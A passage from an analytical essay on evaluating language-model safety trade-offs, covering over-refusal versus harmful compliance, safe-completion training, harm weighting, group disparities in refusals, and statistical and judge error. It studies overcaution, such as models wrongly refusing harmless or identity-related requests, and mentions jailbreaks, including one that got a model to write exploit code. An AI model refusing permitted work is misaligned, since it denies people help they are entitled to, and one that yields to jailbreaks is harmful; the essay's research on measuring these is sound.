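The published rates show that the models do not share a single curve. If they did, with fewer wrong refusals always bringing more misses, no model could dominate another. But 21 of Cui and colleagues' 32 models are dominated, despite the correlation of 0.89, and so are 20 of the 22 models in the audit.

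A stricter model answers fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones, while a more skilled model makes fewer errors of both kinds. Similarly capable chatbots with different policies will therefore show a strong trade-off between the two errors, but a set that mixes strong and weak models may show none, so the correlation depends mainly on which models the researchers collected.

A developer deciding whether to make a model stricter needs that model's own curve, because curves vary widely between models. If 1% of requests were harmful and the harmless ones resembled OR-Bench's hard prompts, adding Cui and colleagues' safety prompt would make GPT-3.5-turbo wrongly refuse about 156 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it refused, compared with about 50 for Mistral-large.

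## Partial answers, unequal harms and absolute limits

A model can answer part of a question, and some harmful answers are worse than others. Helping someone poison a reservoir, for example, is worse than helping them pick a lock. Every comparison so far has ignored these differences by treating a response as either a refusal or an answer and counting all harmful answers as equally bad. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary" in their conclusion, although their benchmark relies on dividing responses into refusals and answers.

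### Responses that fit neither column

The treatment of partial answers can decide whether one method looks better than another. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which presents a training method with adjustable strictness, reports partial refusals separately for OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts:

| Model | Full answer | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.6% | 2.2% | 26.2% |
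| Standard fine-tuning | 59.1% | 1.0% | 39.9% |
| UpSafe°C | 60.2% | 9.7% | 30.1% |

UpSafe°C and standard fine-tuning are almost level, at 39.8% and 40.9%, if partial refusals count as refusals, but UpSafe°C is ahead by ten points if they count as answers. The typical partial refusal was 2,227 characters long, compared with 48 for a full refusal. Many of the partial refusals probably contained something useful, though length alone does not prove it.

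Some responses contain no refusal but still don't help. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) calls this "pseudo-compliance". To catch it, the paper uses a stricter definition of an answer for harmless prompts than for harmful ones.

A refusal can also be useful. In an example from OpenAI, GPT-5 declines to calculate a firing circuit for fireworks, but offers a checklist of what to ask the manufacturer and a circuit template without numbers. A professional who organizes displays would get some value from that, but the two-by-two table would record it as an ordinary over-refusal. The table would also leave out most of what *ALTSTEER* is designed to improve, because that method keeps the model's refusals and adds explanations and safer alternatives. The table also has no category for a blocked request that a weaker model then answers, as happens with Claude Fable 5.

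The fourth awkward case is a harmful answer that adds nothing to what is freely available. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. But if it is right, refusing would have prevented almost no harm, so the gain from stopping the answer, *G* in the earlier derivation, was close to zero.

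### Training on outputs instead of refusals

In 2025, OpenAI changed its training to make more use of partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the company used for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models to comply or refuse depending on whether the request was acceptable. The new training is based on whether the response is safe.

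Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, the model produces responses, and two other models score each one from 0 to 1. One score is for safety under OpenAI's content policy, and the other is for helpfulness, which includes pointing the user to something useful. The reward is the product:

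reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little.

The product itself implies a trade-off between the two errors. Suppose a full answer would score 1 for helpfulness and a good refusal 0.5. The full answer then has the higher expected reward unless the chance that it is a severe violation exceeds 50%. That threshold describes one part of the training, not how GPT-5 behaves, but it shows that scoring outputs still requires weighing the two errors. The product also cannot go below zero, so a severe violation gets the same reward as a useless reply. The penalty is smaller for minor violations, but no larger for catastrophic violations than for other severe ones.

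Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in safety training. The other pair, o3 (trained to refuse) and GPT-5 Thinking (trained on safe completions), differed in many other ways too. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking's responses were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and by 10 points on malicious prompts. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

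Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared responses to 2,000 prompts. The last row of the table comes from a separate automated test on 620 prompts related to biological risks.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe, controlled pair | 87% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful, controlled pair | 30% | 53% |
| Responses rated safe, o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% |
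| Judged more helpful, o3 and GPT-5 | 32% | 56% |
| Unsafe biology responses with moderate or high harm, o3 and GPT-5 | 42.7% | 14.7% |

OpenAI was testing its own method, but the controlled pair and the outside reviewers make the results fairly persuasive. The last row matters most here because GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe answers on these prompts and those it gave were less serious. A harmful compliance rate would show only the drop in number.

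Later evidence on the safety of general answers is less encouraging. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 sets of prompts and tested 20 models on them. Each set asked for help with one task in benign, dual-use and malicious versions. On the dual-use prompts, answers that kept to the requested topic but stayed general were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers and 19% for answers that first turned the request into a safer task. Milder prompts may have been easier to reframe this way, so the lower rate does not show that reframing made the answers safer. Leaving out the steps is not enough when the explanation itself reveals a weak point.

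GPT-5.4 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness in that test, at 0.56 out of 1. When asked separately, it classified many of the prompts it answered unsafely as needing a limited answer or a refusal. Partial answers seem to be rarer with images. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that the GPT-5 family gave safe completions more often than other models, but only in 7.9% of cases on average.

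### Net benefit with several kinds of response

Net benefit can include partial answers if each combination of request and response has its own value. The unit is still one harmful answer prevented, and the starting point is what the user would get without the safety method, which here is a full answer. The formula becomes

net benefit = Σ *π*ᵢ × P(response *j* | request type *i*) × *v*ᵢⱼ

where *π*ᵢ is the share of requests of type *i*, *v*ᵢⱼ is the value of giving them response *j*, and the sum covers every combination. With two types of request and two responses, this is the earlier formula.

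Suppose a wrong refusal is 1/19 as bad as a harmful answer, which is a threshold of 5%. Suppose also that a partial answer prevents 90% of the harm when the request is harmful, and costs a fifth as much as a refusal when it is harmless:

| | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Harmless request** | 0 | −0.2/19 | −1/19 |

Method A always refuses or answers in full, while method B often gives partial answers. Both sets of rates are invented.

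| Response | A, harmful | B, harmful | A, harmless | B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5% | 5% | 96% | 92% |
| Partial answer | 0% | 35% | 0% | 7% |
| Refusal | 95% | 60% | 4% | 1% |

Of 10,000 requests, let 100 be harmful. If partial answers count as refusals, A dominates B, because both stop 95 harmful answers and B makes twice as many wrong refusals. The net benefits are 74.2 for A and 53.3 for B. Counting partial answers as full answers doesn't rescue B, which then scores 54.8. With the values in the table, however, B scores 79.0 and wins:

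- A: 95 − 396/19 = 74.2
- B: 60 + 35 × 0.9 − (99 + 693 × 0.2)/19 = 79.0

B stays ahead of A as long as a partial answer prevents more than about 76% of the harm. The figures from Uppaal and colleagues fall on both sides of that threshold. If 58% of partial answers were as harmful as full ones, partial answers would prevent only 42% of the harm on average, and A would be ahead. If 19% were, they would prevent 81%, and B would be slightly ahead. Anyone who wants credit for partial answers therefore has to measure how safe they are.

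Decision curves still work, because changing the threshold changes only the exchange rate, which is 19 here. If partial answers are worth 0.9, B is better for anyone whose exchange rate is below about 45, which means a threshold above about 2.2%.

Severity can overturn dominance in published results too. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, tested 31 systems on 2,400 hazardous science questions and 600 harmless ones that use the same alarming words. Their harm score is

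harm = hazard level × (executability + net-new risk) / 8

The hazard level, from 1 to 5, depends on the question. Executability, from 1 to 4, measures how far someone could act on the answer. Net-new risk, also from 1 to 4, measures how much the answer adds to public knowledge. A refusal scores zero.

| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | Average harm score | Average when not refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
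| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.3% | 34.3% | 1.80 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.0% | 18.8% | 1.44 | 1.78 |
| o3 | 16.8% | 82.2% | 0.60 | 3.37 |

Kimi dominates GPT-5.4 when the two are compared on refusals alone. But Kimi's average harm score is higher because the answers it gives are more dangerous, so the choice between them depends on how much the extra refusals matter.

The comparison with o3 looks bad for safe completions, since o3 refuses fewer harmless questions than GPT-5.4 and has less than half its harm score. Part of this comes from the scale. Executability and net-new risk both start at 1, so even an answer that nobody could use and that contains nothing new gets a quarter of the maximum for its question. Subtracting 1 from each rating, and ignoring hazard levels, puts GPT-5.4 only about 12% above o3. (The published averages are also slightly higher than the formula permits, so they are better for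 comparing models than as measurements of harm.)

Even on the original scale, o3 keeps its advantage only if it continues to refuse enough questions. If its additional answers were as harmful as its present ones, its harm score would exceed GPT-5.4's once it refused fewer than about 57% of the questions. The version of o3 built for long research tasks refused 45% and scored 1.60. The last column is therefore more useful to a developer who expects attackers to get past refusals, while the average is more useful to one who expects ordinary misuse.

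### Where the weights could come from

The example used invented weights, and several groups have proposed ways to set real ones. The quantity to estimate is *G*, which for one type of request is roughly

*G* = severity × [P(harm | model answers) − P(harm | model refuses)]

The subtraction takes out harm that would happen anyway.

*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) multiplies severity by the chance that a user could carry out the plan after reading the response. To estimate that chance, a language model gives the plan a single difficulty rating from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), based on the expertise, equipment, time and legal risk involved. Most benchmarks ignore difficulty, although it differs between real prompts and test prompts. Harmful prompts in two collections of real conversations had average difficulties of 1.35 and 1.13, and the averages in four common benchmarks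 were about 1.5 times as high.

The measure has two weaknesses as a weight for refusals. First, it does not subtract the harm that would occur without the model's help, so it gives the most weight to acts that are easy to carry out, where that help often makes the least difference. Second, a five-point scale cannot express how much worse some harms are than others. If likelihood fell evenly from 100% at difficulty 1 to 20% at difficulty 5, a catastrophe that takes great effort would score 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as a trivial harm that anyone could do (1 × 1 = 1).

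Other scores add the model's contribution to their remaining components. In SciHazard's formula, a complete set of working instructions that contains nothing new still gets five-eighths of the maximum. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, adds four components worth up to 25 points each, one of which measures how far the answer goes beyond public sources. Instructions copied from a public website could therefore score 75 out of 100. Multiplying by the model's contribution would reduce both scores to zero, which better reflects how little a refusal would achieve.

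The framework for cybersecurity requests by Linder and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to *G*. Two of its ratings together estimate how much a response raises the chance of a successful attack, and a third covers the harm of that attack. One example compares two requests for a way to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. Three standard classifications of attacks put both requests in the same category, but the framework rates the Cisco request as riskier, more technical and less common among honest users.

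The ratings are categories, though, and turning them into weights requires further choices. One response may help with several kinds of attack, and Linder and colleagues suggest using either the average harm or the worst. If a response could help with nine attacks, each with a harm of 1, and a tenth with a harm of 1,000, using the worst harm instead of the average would make the weight about ten times larger (1,000 instead of about 101).

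Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 is for rating jailbreaks, but its four criteria suit harmful answers too:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different attacks it helps with
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could find it

A fuller draft from Anthropic adds up the scores to give one of five levels. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

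Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would count 125 times as much as a low one, whereas a simple 1-to-5 scale allows at most a fivefold difference. This is the most promising proposal for setting weights, although Anthropic calls it an early draft and gives no exact multiplier.

Whichever scale a developer uses, experts seem to agree more about the components of harm than about harm as a whole. Li and colleagues had three doctoral researchers rate answers to 173 dangerous questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk, but only 0.57 when they rated overall harm directly. It therefore makes sense to have experts rate the components and to publish the formula that combines their ratings.

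### The case for absolute limits

Some people will object that no weight, however large, is right for the worst harms. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, are so bad that no number of wrong refusals could be as bad.
2. One successful attacker may be enough to cause such a harm.
3. A model's errors are not independent, since one discovery can open the way to many harmful answers.
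4. An average error rate therefore says little about the danger, and neither does a net benefit calculated from it.
5. For these harms, developers should set absolute limits instead of trading one error against the other.

The first premise is hard to accept literally. Almost any lesson in microbiology very slightly raises the chance of a pandemic. If no number of wrong refusals could outweigh that increase, a model should refuse all such questions, and the developer probably shouldn't release it. Few people who defend absolute limits want this. They usually mean that it would take an enormous number of wrong refusals to outweigh a catastrophe, and that nobody should relax a rule because of a doubtful calculation in a particular case.

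The second premise is plausible for some weapons. If one success causes all the damage, the relevant figure becomes the chance of at least one success. Even a harmful compliance rate of 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

There is good evidence for the third. A "universal" jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, but thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Errors also cluster in ordinary tests. Uppaal and colleagues gave models five wordings of each dual-use prompt. All five responses were safe in 53% of the sets and unsafe in 21%. If each response had the same independent chance of being unsafe, at most about 22% of the sets would have been entirely safe and at most about 1% entirely unsafe.

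But the second and third premises partly conflict. Suppose the 100 attempts all succeed or fail together, with a 1% chance that they succeed. The average error rate is the same as before, but the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 1%. Dependence between attempts makes the worst outcome larger without making a first success more likely. It mainly weakens the evidence from testing, because a thousand test prompts can all get safe responses if none of them uses the technique that works. An attacker needs to find that technique only once and can then share it.

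One reply that keeps the net benefit method is to draw a separate curve for each type of harm, so that good results on shoplifting cannot make up for bad ones on nerve agents. Another is to use very low thresholds for the worst types. Suppose one request in a million is catastrophic to answer, and one such answer is as bad as ten million wrong refusals. Per million requests, running a chatbot with no safety method has a net benefit of 0, and shutting it down has a net benefit of 0.9. A filter that stops 99% of the dangerous requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones scores 0.989. Even with this extreme weight, a good filter scores higher than either having no safety method or shutting the chatbot down. The same calculation shows how strict the filter can be before shutting down becomes the better choice.

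The third reply accepts part of the objection and adds a hard constraint. A developer could first reject any method that lets too many skilled attackers succeed at the worst harms within a fixed time, and then rank the remaining methods by net benefit on everything else. This has the same fault as the caps on over-refusal discussed earlier, but that seems acceptable for catastrophic harms because commercial pressure cannot easily weaken the rule. The limit must be above zero, because no test can show that a method never fails.

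Companies already write rules of this kind. Anthropic intends Fable 5's filters to block every request in a "prohibited" group that includes ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. It says such help benefits attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic has thus judged *G* and *L* once for a whole category instead of for each request.

Even an absolute rule involves trade-offs over borderline requests, because a developer must decide how many harmless requests to block for each additional harmful one it catches. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless to be surer of catching harmful ones, and calls this a "safety margin". After the Amazon report, it trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

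The objection is valid against a single average over all types of harm, and against using net benefit alone for catastrophic misuse, where the weight is close to arbitrary and the error rate against skilled attackers is mostly unknown. It does not show that developers should stop weighing the two errors for fraud, theft and most hacking, where harms are limited and they can estimate error rates. Even for the worst harms, two methods that both meet the limit may refuse very different numbers of biology students, so a developer still needs a way to choose between them.

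### Who bears the errors

An average refusal rate can also hide differences between prompts about different groups. Al Hasan and Biswas sorted the harmless ToxiGen prompts by the group they mention. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of them overall, but 11.52% of those about Latino people and 16.32% of those about Jewish people. The related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

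Llama-3.1-8B's greater strictness on prompts about Jewish people doesn't seem to prevent more harm, which might have justified it. The model gave harmful answers to 0.19% of the hateful prompts about Jewish people, against 0.11% for all groups. Both rates are low and depend heavily on the judge, but on these figures the model did worse than average on both harmful answers and wrongful refusals. That suggests it is not just too strict but also poor at telling hateful statements about Jewish people from harmless ones.

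Al Hasan and Biswas's audit gives weaker support for its broader conclusion that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. The figures show this clearly only for Airavata-7B, which gave harmful answers to 8.99% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 5.66% for the group with the next-highest rate. Among the 13 groups, DeepSeek-R1-7B's rate was lowest for people with mental disabilities (0.05%) and highest for Jewish people (0.59%).

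The overall refusal rate for harmless requests can fall while the rate for requests about one group rises sharply. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless requests mention Jewish people, and a new method doubles the refusal rate for those requests from 16.32% to 32.64%. That adds only 0.33 percentage points to the overall rate. If the method also lowered the rate for all other harmless requests by half a percentage point, the overall rate would fall. Net benefit would then rise if the number of harmful answers stayed the same, so a developer looking only at a decision curve would adopt the method.

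The remedy is to calculate error rates for each group and look at the worst as well as the average. Equal rates are a poor goal by themselves, since a developer could achieve them by refusing other prompts more often. The rates also describe prompts that mention a group, not the people who send them. In ordinary use, many such prompts would come from students, journalists and others outside the group, though people asking about their own religion or family would probably encounter the problem most often.

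Wrong refusals also differ in severity. *IatroBench* (2026), a set of medical scenarios, separately scores the harm a model does by withholding help and the harm it does by what it says. One pair of scenarios concerns tapering off benzodiazepines. Stopping these sedatives suddenly is dangerous, so an unhelpful reply could do more harm than thousands of refused requests for jokes. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates how likely advice is to harm the particular user, because a suggestion to borrow money may suit one person and ruin another.

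Refusals may also do more harm than average to people who turn to chatbots in distress. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users gave refusals an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. With so few people, that gap could easily be chance, and the examples they rated came mostly from complaints. The interviews are more informative. Participants wanted chatbots to be clear about their limits beforehand, to refuse without ending the support, and to suggest help that fits the person's situation. A refusal that does these things harms the user less than one that ends the conversation, but an over-refusal rate would count them the same.

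## Sampling error and disagreement between judges

Falcon3-7B's lead over Qwen-2.5-7B at thresholds below about 0.019% depends on about one harmful answer to OR-Bench's 655 harmful prompts. A slightly different set of prompts could have put Qwen ahead at every threshold.

### Zero failures in 655 prompts

Al Hasan and Biswas publish 95% confidence intervals of 0.00% ± 0.00 for Falcon and 0.16% ± 0.31 for Qwen. Taken literally, Falcon's interval means that it certainly never gives a harmful answer, while Qwen's includes rates below zero. Both intervals match the usual formula, rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / *n*), which is unreliable when failures are this rare.

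The rule of three works better when a test finds no failures. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. The limit is 0.5% for 600 prompts and 0.46% for 655, which is nearly three times the rate measured for Qwen.

If Falcon's true failure rate were also 0.16%, it would still have about a 35% chance of having no failures on the same test. Showing that its rate is below 0.16% would take about 1,900 prompts without a failure. Half of the audited models had no failures on XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, but this shows only that each model's rate is probably below 1.5%.

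The intervals below use an exact binomial calculation for the two lowest rates and the audit's own figures for the rest. Falcon's upper limit is slightly above 0.46% because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 9.3% to 9.7% | 0% to 0.56% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.74% to 0.86% | 0.004% to 0.85% |
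| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.22% to 0.30% | 26.2% to 33.2% |

### Intervals for a difference in net benefit

When two models answer the same prompts, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the difference between their scores with a paired standard error. The two models often fail on the same prompts, so some of the sampling error from the choice of prompts cancels out in the difference, and comparing two separate intervals ignores this.

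Suppose method A gives 30 harmful answers to 600 prompts and method B gives 20. If the results are treated as separate samples, the failure rates differ by 1.7 percentage points ± 2.3, which could easily be chance. But if both methods fail on 18 of the same prompts, their results differ on only 14 prompts, and B does better on 12 of them. The interval then shrinks to ± 1.2 points and no longer includes zero. Readers can't calculate this narrower interval from the two published rates alone, because they also need to know how many failures the methods share.

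For Falcon and Qwen the overlap is known, since Falcon had no failures to share. A score interval for paired data, which copes with small counts, puts Qwen's harmful compliance rate between 0.43 points below Falcon's and 0.87 points above it. At 1% prevalence, this gives the following intervals for net benefit:

| Threshold probability | Qwen's lead over Falcon, in harmful answers prevented per 10,000 requests | 95% interval |
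|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5 | 7.8 to 9.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 0.0 to 1.3 |
| 0.01% | −0.07 | −0.8 to 0.5 |

Qwen's advantage at a threshold of 1% is secure because it depends on over-refusal, which the audit measured on 80,359 prompts. At thresholds below about 0.1%, either model could be better. The same calculation for each model separately at the 1% threshold gives a net benefit of about 98.3 to 99.2 for Qwen and 89.8 to 90.7 for Falcon. All these intervals treat prevalence as known, although uncertainty about prevalence can matter more than sampling error.

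*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) used the bootstrap to get intervals for differences in net benefit at a few chosen thresholds. For refusals, this means drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping both models' responses to each prompt together, recalculating the difference, and repeating this many times. The method works well for common errors but fails for Falcon, because resampling 655 successes never produces a failure.

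In *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca*, Cruz and Korthauer (2024) start with a range of possible error rates and update it with the data. If every rate is equally likely at the start, this method gives a 75% probability, based on the OR-Bench results, that Falcon's true harmful compliance rate is lower than Qwen's. The probability that Falcon has the higher net benefit is about 59% at a threshold of 0.01% and about 1% at 0.1%. These figures assume independence between the two models' results, but they are easier to use than an interval that includes zero.

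### Whether net benefit needs a significance test

Vickers and colleagues (2023) argue against requiring a difference in net benefit to be statistically significant. Their example is a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. One gets there on time in 70% of cases and the other in 67% (p = 0.6). The statistician has to take one of them, and it would be silly to choose by coin toss just because the difference isn't significant. Similarly, a doctor deciding on a biopsy can't wait for another study.

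They also show how much data is needed to reach statistical significance. The model described earlier, which would spare 9 men in 100 a biopsy, has a p value of 0.058 in a hypothetical study of 600 men. A study would need to be four or five times larger to have a reasonable chance of a significant result. At a 5% threshold, even 250,000 men would be too few. Insisting on significance would keep doctors from using a model that is probably better than what they do now.

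Other statisticians want the uncertainty reported. Kerr and colleagues, quoted in the 2023 paper, say policy makers "need some quantification of uncertainty", especially when the current policy is to treat nobody. Marsh and colleagues use intervals to decide whether a biological marker deserves more research. Vickers and colleagues themselves suggested in 2008 that doctors might want to be fairly sure before changing an accepted practice.

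Cruz and Korthauer attribute the disagreement to different attitudes to risk. Someone who cares only about the expected result should choose the option with the highest net benefit and use the uncertainty to decide whether to collect more data. A more cautious person may keep the current practice until the evidence is stronger, because replacing it too early can cause unrecoverable costs.

The case against significance tests is convincing when a developer has to choose between two new methods, since choosing neither may be the worst option. It is weaker when a new method would replace one that already works. The argument from sample size is also weaker for refusals, because testing another thousand prompts costs far less than enrolling another thousand patients.

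Cruz and Korthauer describe the expected value of perfect information, a way to judge whether more testing is worthwhile. It is the average net benefit lost by choosing on present evidence rather than on the true rates. For Falcon and Qwen at a 0.01% threshold and 1% prevalence, the loss is about 0.066 harmful answers per 10,000 requests. For a service with a million requests a day, that is equivalent to six or seven harmful answers a day, which would easily justify more test prompts.

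Overlapping confidence bands are a poor test of whether two curves differ. A 2026 medical paper, *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires*, advises caution about its best model because that model's band overlapped the other curves. Vickers and colleagues point out that such curves rise and fall together when the sample changes, so a difference can be well established even when the bands overlap.

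### How many tests a release decision needs

The number of tests to run can also be based on how much loss a mistake would cause. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) starts with the loss ratio, which is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If the ratio is 100, a developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100.

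Kaur compares two possibilities: the model gives harmful answers at some rate *p*, or at half that rate, which counts as acceptable. Each test without a harmful answer multiplies the odds of the worse possibility by (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2), which is only slightly below 1. Starting from even odds, the number of clean tests needed to reach 1 to 100 is

*n* ≥ ln(0.01) / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
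|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

By the same reasoning, Falcon's clean result on 655 prompts is strong evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. It lowers the odds of a 1% harm rate versus a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 27, but lowers the odds of a 0.1% rate versus a 0.05% rate by a factor of only 1.4.

Detecting a difference between two models takes even more prompts than this. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. With a benchmark of 520 prompts, the chance of detecting it is about 23%. Running both models on the same prompts should reduce the number needed, though probably not to the size of most current benchmarks.

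Kaur's loss ratio concerns the release of a model, so it can't be used to weigh a harmful answer against a wrong refusal. The harm from delaying a release differs from the harm from refusing a chemistry question. The calculation also leaves out over-refusal.

### Errors made by the judge

Using more prompts reduces sampling error but does not correct a judge's labeling errors. Across models and benchmarks, the over-refusal rates from the audit's two judges had a correlation of 0.990, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on individual labels beyond chance, was 0.847. For harmful compliance, the correlation was only 0.356. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% according to the Llama judge and 1.12% according to the Qwen judge. The judges disagreed mostly on responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

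One author checked 50 disagreements from XSTest and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. These add up to 88, but the total could be at most 50 if the judges gave different labels each time and only one label could be right. Perhaps the check treated refusals and safe answers as the same label. The check also covers too few responses to show which judge is more accurate on OR-Bench.

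A simple formula shows how a judge's errors distort a harmful compliance rate *h*:

measured rate = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

Here *s* is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *f* is the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose *s* is 90% and *f* is 1%. A true rate of 0.16% is then measured as 1.14%, mostly false flags, while a true rate of 30% is measured as 27.7%. These errors raise low rates and lower high ones, which shrinks the measured gap between a safe model and an unsafe one. The tenfold disagreement over Llama-3.1-8B could arise if one judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses.

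Over-refusal rates follow the same formula, with refusals in place of harmful answers. If a judge mistook 0.5% of ordinary answers for refusals, more than half of Qwen-2.5-7B's 0.80% over-refusal rate would be error. Cui and colleagues used keyword matching to detect refusals in their full OR-Bench set, which differed from GPT-4's labels by 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. A gap that size hardly matters for a model that refuses half of the prompts, but it could change the ranking of models that refuse less than 1%. High agreement between judges doesn't rule this out, because two judges can make the same mistake.

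Judges also err in different directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges' labels with the human majority label on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task found 97.4% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. Three general-purpose models found 64.8%, 17.4% and 5.9%, so using the third as judge could make a dangerous model look almost perfectly safe.

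*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses 6,442 human-checked labels, reports the opposite problem, in which common judges overstate how often attacks succeed. The overstatement is largest for attacks that try many variations of a prompt. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, an attack that gets 50 safe responses still has about a 40% chance of being counted as a success.

### Correcting a rate with hand-labeled responses

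A developer can estimate a judge's errors by having people label some of the same responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from epidemiology, which rearranges the formula above:

corrected rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a steering method for models that accept audio, supplies the counts for an example. People checked 500 of its judge's labels:

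| | Judge says safe | Judge says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Human says safe** | 271 | 43 |
| **Human says unsafe** | 3 | 183 |

The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe responses, so *s* is 98.4%, and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, so *f* is 13.7%. Suppose it then flags 20% of a new model's responses to 655 harmful prompts. The corrected rate is (20 − 13.7) / (98.4 − 13.7), or about 7.4%. Reporting the judge's figure directly would overstate the problem by a factor of nearly three. (The 500 responses were a stratified sample. If the researchers chose them according to the judge's labels, *s* and *f* would first need reweighting.)

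The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw one. The ordinary interval around 20% is about 17% to 23%, while Lee and colleagues' interval, which accounts for uncertainty in *s* and *f*, is 1.6% to 12.8%. More than half of the variance comes from estimating *f* on 314 safe responses, so labeling more safe responses would narrow the interval more than adding prompts. Lee and colleagues propose labeling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labeling between safe and unsafe responses to make the interval as narrow as possible.

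A judge that wrongly flags 13.7% of safe responses could not distinguish a rate of 0.00% from one of 0.16%, even with a correction of this kind. When flags are rare, people can read every flagged response. The audit's judge flagged about one response from Falcon and Qwen combined. To look for harmful answers it missed, people would have to read the other 1,300 or so responses, which is tedious but possible.

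Using one correction for two models is risky because the judge's error rates can differ between them. All 43 false flags in *SARSteer* were refusals followed by harmless explanations or alternatives, so a judge that makes this error would overstate harmful compliance for a method that explains its refusals. Suppose two methods both have a true harmful compliance rate of 5%, and the judge catches 95% of harmful answers from each. It wrongly flags 2% of safe responses from the first method, which refuses bluntly, and 10% from the second, which explains its refusals. The measured rates are 6.7% and 14.3%. Applying the first method's correction to both gives 5.0% and 13.2%, which makes the false difference slightly larger.

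Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which a shared correction reversed the result of comparing two models' answers to biology exam questions. Fiedler measured judge quality by the Youden index, *s* − *f*. For one judge, the index was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. He recommends checking the index separately for each model and sharing a correction only if the two values are close. If the index is low for either model, even separate corrections may be unreliable.

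### Refusals that change with the wording

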